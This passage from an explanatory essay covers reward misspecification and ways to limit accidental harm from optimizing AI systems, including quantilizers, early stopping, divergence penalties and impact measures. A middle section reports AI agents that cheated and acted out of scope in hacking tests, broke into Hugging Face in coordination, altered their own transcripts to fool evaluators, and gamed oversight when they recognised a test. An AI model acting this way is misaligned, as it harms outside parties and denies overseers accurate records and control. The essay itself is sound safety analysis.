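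For instance, suppose a system runs the new town's buses and earns a point for every bus, by day or by night. People gain 1 from each daytime bus. They lose 0.5 from each night bus, because it wakes them up. The streets have room for two buses an hour by day and six by night. Starting from none, the system adds day and night buses at the same rate, since both are worth the same to it:

| Buses by day | Buses by night | Proxy score | Value to people |
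|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

The proxy and the true value rise together for the first half of the route. Once the daytime streets are full, the system can gain more points only by adding night buses, and each further point takes away half a point of people's sleep. This happens without the system changing its objective or learning anything about sleep, because it has run out of ways to score that also happened to help.

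In this example, the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards is about 72 degrees. When the angle is below 90 degrees, true reward is certain to rise at first if the agent starts away from the sides. Each time the agent reaches another side, it changes direction again, which creates a new risk that true reward will fall. This is why a fall is more likely under greater optimization pressure and less likely when the angle is small. In the resource model described earlier, the budget has the same effect as these sides.

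### Stopping before the fall

If designers know how far the proxy might be from the true reward, they can work out when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that optimization should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \lVert R_1 \rVert \sin\theta,$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction, counting only the part that behaviour can affect. In other words, once the agent has to change its behaviour a lot for each further point, some possible true reward may be falling.

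In the bus example, $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is 1.41. The system gains 1.41 points per unit of change while it is adding both kinds of bus, and 1 point per unit afterwards. If the designers allow for an angle of 72 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so the system stops at two buses of each kind, which is where people are best off. If they wrongly believe the angle is at most 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.91, and the system continues to six night buses.

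Stopping early can also forgo gains when the proxy is good. Suppose people in the town like night buses and gain 0.5 from each. They would be best off with all six, at a total of 5, but the cautious rule stops at 3. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. The loss was smaller when the proxy was known to be close.

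The guarantee depends on the angle, which the experimenters knew but real designers would have to estimate. Calculating the exact region of possible behaviour is also impractical for a large problem, and Karwowski and colleagues used approximations even in their small worlds. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential, as it would be for a system that could injure people.

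### Unrequested actions by AI agents

No one has measured a curve like Gao's for systems that act in the real world. Existing measurements mostly count how often language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, do something nobody asked for. Whether these counts rise or fall from one model to the next depends on the test.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill in July 2026. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model cheated at least sometimes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

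OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better than Sol. OpenAI's evaluation gives agents difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the targets they are allowed to attack. Without the safeguards that normally accompany the released product, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in simulated office work, such as losing data or making unauthorized payments.

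AISI's own test of the two models, published on 28 September 2026, gave the opposite result. AISI measured how often they carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on a supplier whose software many others use. The attacks were simulated, and their targets were outside the task's scope. A pre-release version of Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Astra's figure comes from runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, switched off.

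These results are compatible because they come from different situations. OpenAI designed its evaluation after a real incident in July, and it may have trained Astra to handle similar situations well. Good behaviour there wouldn't necessarily carry over to a test designed by someone else. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the true rate were 3%, an evaluation with 100 cases would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

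A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI measures a version of this, which it calls "oversight gaming", in Astra's system card, a report on the model's safety tests. A model does this when it reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. But OpenAI can count only the cases in which the model writes such reasoning down.

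A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of AISI's runs, and that Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. They would then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, very close to the reported figures. These success rates are invented, but they show how the same tendency can do more harm in a more capable system. A weak model may have a low rate of harm only because it isn't good at what it attempts.

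### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on hacking skill and were supposed to work alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

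OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran an unusually persistent internal model. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

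METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers within hours. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

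Only some of the harm was accidental. The break-in was useful to the agents, because the information they were after was supposed to be inside. The disruption and repair costs were side effects, since the agents would have gained just as much without them. Hugging Face had no part in the test or in the agents' goal. But the agents were adversarial toward their own evaluators. They researched how to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

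The group did things that no single agent could have done. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the rest of the group. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages were about the attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test, which is a bad sign for plans that depend on people noticing a harm and stopping it.

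METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some of the studied agents' communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without notice. The findings about motive are probably still broadly right, because they come from many transcripts in which the studied agents wrote out their reasoning.

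### How often harm happens and how large it is

The Hugging Face attack counts as 700 failures if we count agents and as one if we count incidents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 were 3.5% of them. A failure rate per agent doesn't show that these agents worked together and caused one large problem, instead of the hundreds of small ones they might have caused separately.

Rare failures can also be serious. Anthropic, which develops Claude, searched its records for cases where Claude had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be closed off from it. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three real organizations in such tests.

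Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts is about one in 2.3 million. This rate understates the danger, because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone. A more informative rate would count only runs in which a model had a real internet connection, a hard task and an outside target within reach. All four incidents came from tests that one partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet, so the rate among such runs must be far higher.

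In another incident, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine test at AISI. AISI describes the behaviour as new. OpenAI says two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. These counts don't show that Sol is safer, because they depend on how many runs each model had.

Estimating whether harm grows with capability requires the rate of failures, the size of each one, and the number of opportunities for failure, measured for a series of models under the same conditions. The published figures for the agents described here are mostly rates. Even if Astra goes out of bounds less often than Sol in ordinary use, total harm could still rise if Astra's worst failures are larger.

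### Differences in access, safeguards and training

These incidents all happened in unusual conditions. AISI had given its agents live internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, and had turned off the hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. It told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet, so Claude may have had reason to think its targets were imaginary. Anthropic's models also ran without the safeguards in the released versions.

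Stronger models usually also get wider access, longer tasks and different training, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in their behaviour. If an older model works in a sealed simulation and its successor is connected to the internet, the connection alone may explain why only the successor harms an outsider. Access and capability tend to rise together because people give more access to more capable systems. An experiment can separate the effects of capability and access by holding access fixed, but the total harm in the world depends on both.

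Training can make systems safer even as they become more capable. The rate fell from 48% for Sol to 0% for Astra, a stronger successor from the same company. Capability was not the only thing that changed between the two models, so the fall doesn't prove that stronger systems are naturally safer, and AISI's figures don't prove the opposite.

### What these agents know about people

Present language models have a lot of information about people, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human judgements. The argument from indifference concerns systems that have little or no such information, so present models are only indirect evidence about those systems.

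The Hugging Face attack depended on knowledge of people. The agents expected an evaluator to read their records and tried to work out what it would find suspicious. They negotiated, gave one another orders and recognized somebody else's computer system as a possible source of clues. A program that knew only about track and tunnels couldn't have done any of this, so the incident doesn't show that a system without knowledge of people would become more harmful in the same way.

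METR reports that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. This casts doubt on the hope that understanding people will be enough to restrain a system.

The traffic experiment is closer to the case in question because its agents had data only on positions and speeds. It shows that accidental harm can rise with capability in a system that has no data about the people it harms. But the agents could only speed up and slow down, so the harm was limited to delaying the passengers in a few simulated cars. A more direct test would give agents of increasing strength, also with no data about people, a much wider range of actions in a simulated town and measure what happened to the residents.

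## Ways to cap the harm

Developers can try to limit accidental harm even though they can't yet measure how fast it grows. People can review what a system produces before anyone uses it, or stop and revise the system when results get worse. Developers can also make the system search less hard, or penalize it for the changes it makes to the world.

### Human review

Suppose engineers test the transport system on data from an invented city, then from much stranger ones, and every network looks sensible. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that this is better evidence that the system works if it has no human model, because it can't have designed the networks to win the reviewers' approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. The score shows fairly well what a student knows if they studied the material, but mainly shows that they can pass exams if they studied past papers.

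For example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system predicts the reviewers so well that they also approve 90% of its bad designs, that chance falls to 50%, the same as without review.

Repeated reviews can weaken the reviewers' evidence even if the system has no information about the reviewers. Each time they reject a design, the developers change it and try again, which selects for versions whose mistakes the reviewers miss. If every version is bad and reviewers wrongly approve one in ten, at least one of ten versions will pass 65% of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than a search for approval inside the system, because it operates much less often. Choosing one of ten versions amounts to only about 3 bits of selection.

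Independent review also has a drawback. A system without a human model can't infer what people meant, so someone has to turn what people want into a task the system can do without that information.

Reviewers also find only the problems they look for. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online, but the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. He could have learned this by asking the model, but he didn't think to. Nobody can take the plans back, so anyone who can build the generator can now build a nuclear weapon.

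One commenter objected that this is a story about misuse. Dangerous technology could spread this way even if the model did exactly what its developers wanted, and the remedy would be to control who can use the model and for what. This seems largely right, since people would die only if someone chose to build the bomb. But the same gap in review can cause harm without malice. Another commenter mentioned generators that leak radiation, or that explode if the materials aren't pure enough. An owner who never asked about purity could die in an accident.

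Wentworth concludes that safety shouldn't depend on every user asking the right questions. Some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, so safety depends on the designers getting the protection right once rather than on users being careful every time. He adds that people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, where they are least likely to know what to ask.

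Rohin Shah replied that nothing is completely safe, and that the size of the risk is what matters. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and thought they could keep falling towards zero with AI. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk stays small even over unlimited time. For example, if the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century is 63%. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is just under 10%.

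The argument that people learn from accidents works well for accidents they survive and study, but it is weaker for a first accident that can't be undone. New capabilities may also create hazards faster than people learn about the old ones.

A system could also warn people without being asked, but it would need information about what they want to avoid. Wentworth thinks systems increasingly need their own model of what people want as they become more capable. Such a model would make audits less independent, so developers can't fully have both unprompted warnings and independent audits. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest deciding early whether to model humans, because they think it is worth doing very well or not at all.

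### Stopping or revising the system

When review misses a harm, people may still notice it later and change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an optimizer drives unmentioned features to their lowest values, also modeled designers who can step in. At regular intervals, these designers look at the state of the world and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off.

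To choose the features for the next proxy, they use each feature's sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much true utility people gain when the optimizer spends one more unit of resources on feature $i$. The proxy should contain the most sensitive features. If the optimizer wastes nothing, any rise in this proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started. Designers then have to choose a new proxy before the optimizer leaves that neighbourhood.

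In the recommendation system described earlier, a feature with value $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. Revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, so their sensitivity is 0.5. Diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so theirs is 0.07. The right proxy to start with is therefore one made of revenue and engagement quality. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends. Designers who switch the system off at that point get the best possible total, 20, instead of the 14.1 it would reach if left running.

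The guarantee depends on how fast the world changes. If it changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per day and designers check it every $\delta$ days, it can move by at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks, and the proxy has to remain reliable over that distance. If a stronger system changes the world a thousand times faster, designers must check a thousand times as often, or slow the system down, to keep the same bound.

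Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best possible state if each proxy contains the most and least sensitive features and the optimizer leaves all the others unchanged. Neth doubts that anyone could meet these conditions. Designers would have to measure every feature, as well as true utility to calculate the sensitivities, but people use proxies because they can't measure these things. He also doubts that a system can hold a feature constant if nobody can measure it.

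Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which people let a system optimize the best proxy they can find, stop it once things start to get worse overall, then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, whereas the early-stopping rule for reinforcement learning requires an estimate of how wrong the proxy could be. Neth's method may never reach the best outcome, and it won't produce any improvement if things get worse immediately, but it should prevent a long decline.

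One of his doubts is that harm may appear late. In the earlier example, an action of size $x$ brings a benefit of $x$ and an unmodelled harm of $0.01x^2$, so net value peaks at 25. Suppose the harm shows up two years after the action. If the system raises $x$ by 1 a month, people see things start to get worse in month 74 and stop it immediately. The true net value, including harm that hasn't appeared yet, is then about 19, which is still good. If the system raises $x$ by 10 a month, people see the decline and stop it in month 29, but by then $x$ is 290 and the true net value is −551.

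People also have to work out what caused the decline. They might switch off a useful system because a natural disaster made things worse while it was running. Improvements with other causes could also hide the damage a harmful system does. Institutions sometimes have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth still thinks that making systems accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.

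### Selecting less

Reviewing and stopping both depend on people noticing the harm. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted set of options, can limit even harms that nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and accidentally crashes the market. A quantilizer choosing from actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them would tend to pick a profitable but fairly ordinary trade.

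The proof of the limit is short. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the chance of drawing option $a$ from the trusted set, and let $h(a)$ be its harm, which is never negative. The expected harm of a random trusted option is then

$$c = \sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a).$$

A quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction $q$ and makes each remaining option $1/q$ times as likely, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. (If options tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to $\gamma$.) Its probability $P(a)$ of choosing any option is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

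$$\sum_a P(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac{c}{q}.$$

Keeping the top fraction $q$ takes $n = \log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimization, so $n$ bits multiply expected harm by at most $2^n$.

For example, suppose one in a million trusted options causes a disaster. If a disaster counts as 1 unit of harm, then $c = 0.000001$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has an expected harm of at most 0.0001, which means at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

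| Fraction kept | Bits | Average score, in standard deviations | Chance of disaster if unrelated to score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain |

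The last column gives an upper bound on the risk, reached only if every disastrous option scores above the cut-off. In the earlier toy model with a correlation of 0.3, the best of 1,000 designs was 13 times as likely to be extremely harmful as a random one. The corresponding upper bound is 1,000 times, because taking the best of $N$ random draws makes any option at most $N$ times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw.

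Unlike the argument from indifference, the bound holds even when harm depends on the score. It covers deception too, if deceptive options are rare in the trusted set. Quantilizers also achieve the highest expected score of any method that makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is in the trusted set.

But the trusted set has to be safe, which is hard to check. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a million options, developers would need about three million trials without a disaster. The set also has to contain options good enough for the task. If only one human research plan in a billion would cure a cancer, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about a billionth to choose such a plan reliably, and the ceiling on harm would be a billion times $c$.

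A model trained on human data may also be less safe than a typical person. A commenter on the fusion scenario supposed that 99% of people who invented such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet. The published designs would then come from the careless 1%, and a model trained on published text would imitate them.

Ryan Carey points out in *when to use quantilization* that the bound counts only harm, although trusted options may also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the options do 1,000 units of hidden good and half do 1,000 units of hidden damage, so their average hidden effect is zero. If the damaging options score higher, a quantilizer keeps them and discards the beneficial options that balanced them. The bound still holds, but it gives little reassurance because $c$ is 500. Carey shows that if people know only the average hidden effect, and individual options can be arbitrarily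 good or bad, the only safe strategy is to copy the trusted behaviour without any selection.

Repeated decisions are a problem too. If a system picks ten construction steps in a row, each from the top 1%, it can make a particular sequence $100^{10}$ times as likely as it was in the trusted set. Each step could be harmless while the whole sequence cuts off the town's water. Choosing from the top 1% of complete ten-step plans instead would keep the limit at 100 times, but it would leave only 6.6 bits of selection for the entire plan.

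Finally, a system that settles for a good enough result may build a second system that maximizes without limit, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would probably avoid this if building such a system is very unusual by the standards of the trusted set. It may become less unusual as people routinely delegate work to AI.

### Staying close to known behaviour

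The quantilizer bound holds regardless of the proxy's quality. But designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary conditions, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this in *Correlated Proxies* to get a different guarantee. They start with a base policy, a known way of behaving such as a model of how people drive. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations this behaviour leads to. When people drive normally, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

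To measure how far a system has moved from the base policy, they compare how often each one takes a given action in a given situation, with later times counting for less. If these frequencies are $\mu$ for the system and $\mu_0$ for the base policy, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

Now measure rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $x$ be the system's gain in proxy reward. Then

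$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{x - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most that the remainder can add to the proxy score of a system this close to the base policy. If $r = 0.8$, $x = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the system moves further from the base policy to get the same proxy gain, so that $\chi^2 = 4$, that minimum falls to −0.25, and people may be worse off than under the base policy.

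The same formula applies to a quantilizer, whose divergence from its trusted set is $1/q - 1$. A stronger search needs a better proxy to keep the same guarantee. If scores follow a bell curve, picking from the top half is sure to beat a random trusted option, on average, only if the correlation is above about 0.6, and picking from the top 1% requires a correlation above 0.96.

The usual KL penalty for language models compares only the actions that the new and old models would take. Besides failing when errors are heavy-tailed, it can miss the consequences of a single action. For example, a driver who takes one wrong turn and then drives normally for an hour ends up in the wrong town, even though almost every action was ordinary. Laidlaw and colleagues compare situations as well as actions, so they would count the whole hour as a difference.

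The method was tested in simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood sugar, and on a language model. In each case, optimizing the proxy alone left true reward below the base policy's level. Penalizing differences from the base policy in the situations reached led to better true reward throughout. Penalizing differences in actions was harder to get right, and in some settings it was difficult to prevent the drop in true reward and still improve on the base policy.

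This method depends on a base policy that is already acceptable. The rewards must also have a finite standard deviation, which rules out very heavy tails like those of the faulty scores described earlier. If the base policy never enters some situation, any system that might enter it has infinite divergence from the base policy. That protects people from untested conditions, but it also prevents the system from doing anything really new.

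### Penalizing impact

An impact penalty lets a system try new things but penalises it for the changes it causes. In the simplest case, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the system must leave every feature that the proxy omits unchanged. Any gain in the proxy then benefits people, provided that the proxy correctly weights the features it includes. But designers don't have a full list of the omitted features, so researchers have looked for more general measures of change.

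Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, the state that the world would be in if the system had done nothing. Write $R(x;y)$ for how easily the system can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 if it's impossible to 1 if it takes no time. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states in the set $S$:

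$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The system then maximizes its proxy minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose a description of the new town records only whether an old bridge is standing and whether a beetles' nest is intact, which gives four possible states. Ignoring travel time, demolishing the bridge makes two of them unreachable, so $d = 0.5$. Closing it for a day leaves all four reachable, so $d = 0$. With $\beta = 20$, the system will demolish the bridge only if doing so raises its proxy by more than 10.

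Relative reachability counts only lost options, so a system that takes over the town's power station might pay nothing. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, also penalizes gains. The system gets $n$ extra goals, which may be chosen at random, and its reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of goal $i$ the system could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the system could achieve 10, 8 and 5 on three extra goals if it did nothing. If demolishing the bridge changes these to 4, 8 and 7, the average change is about 2.7. If taking over the power station raises all three to 20, the average change is about 12.3, so the penalty is much larger. The penalty therefore applies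 to both accidental damage and gathering resources for later use.

The most common objection is that choosing what counts as impact still depends on human values. In the example above, destroying the beetles' nest gets the same penalty as destroying the bridge, because each makes half the states unreachable. Anyone who thinks the bridge matters more has to give it extra weight. A more detailed description doesn't help, since it might include the position of every pebble in the river, and someone has to decide which of these differences to ignore. Using inaction as the baseline is also a problem, because if a system cures a disease, the survivors count as a large change from what would have happened if it had done nothing.

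This objection is strongest for small and medium harms. A plan that kills everyone would change almost any reasonable description of the world, so even a crude measure may catch it. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore list impact measures among the approaches that don't rely on human models. They add that these measures make most sense for systems that act directly in the world, and that such systems probably need human models anyway.

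It's also hard to set the penalty. Suppose a harmful plan would gain a system 1,000 points and has an impact of 50, while a useful plan would gain 30 and has an impact of 2. To deter the harmful plan, the penalty must be more than 20 points per unit of impact. But at anything above 15, the useful plan isn't worthwhile either, so the system does nothing. If a stronger search finds a version of the harmful plan with the same impact but worth 10,000 points, the penalty has to exceed 200 points per unit.

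A large enough gain can therefore always outweigh a fixed penalty, so the penalty doesn't cap the harm. Developers could instead forbid any plan with an impact above 10. This would allow the useful plan and block the harmful one no matter how large its gain, so measured impact would stay bounded at any level of optimization power. But it would also block a new railway with an impact of 40, even if everyone in town wanted it.

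Information is especially hard to handle in this way. Posting the plans for the fusion generator changes almost nothing at first, but nobody can undo it. Wentworth points out that a system restricted to reversible actions couldn't share information, and so could do very little for anyone. An impact measure that ignores what readers do with the plans leaves out the bomb, but one that counts everything they do also penalizes the cheap electricity.
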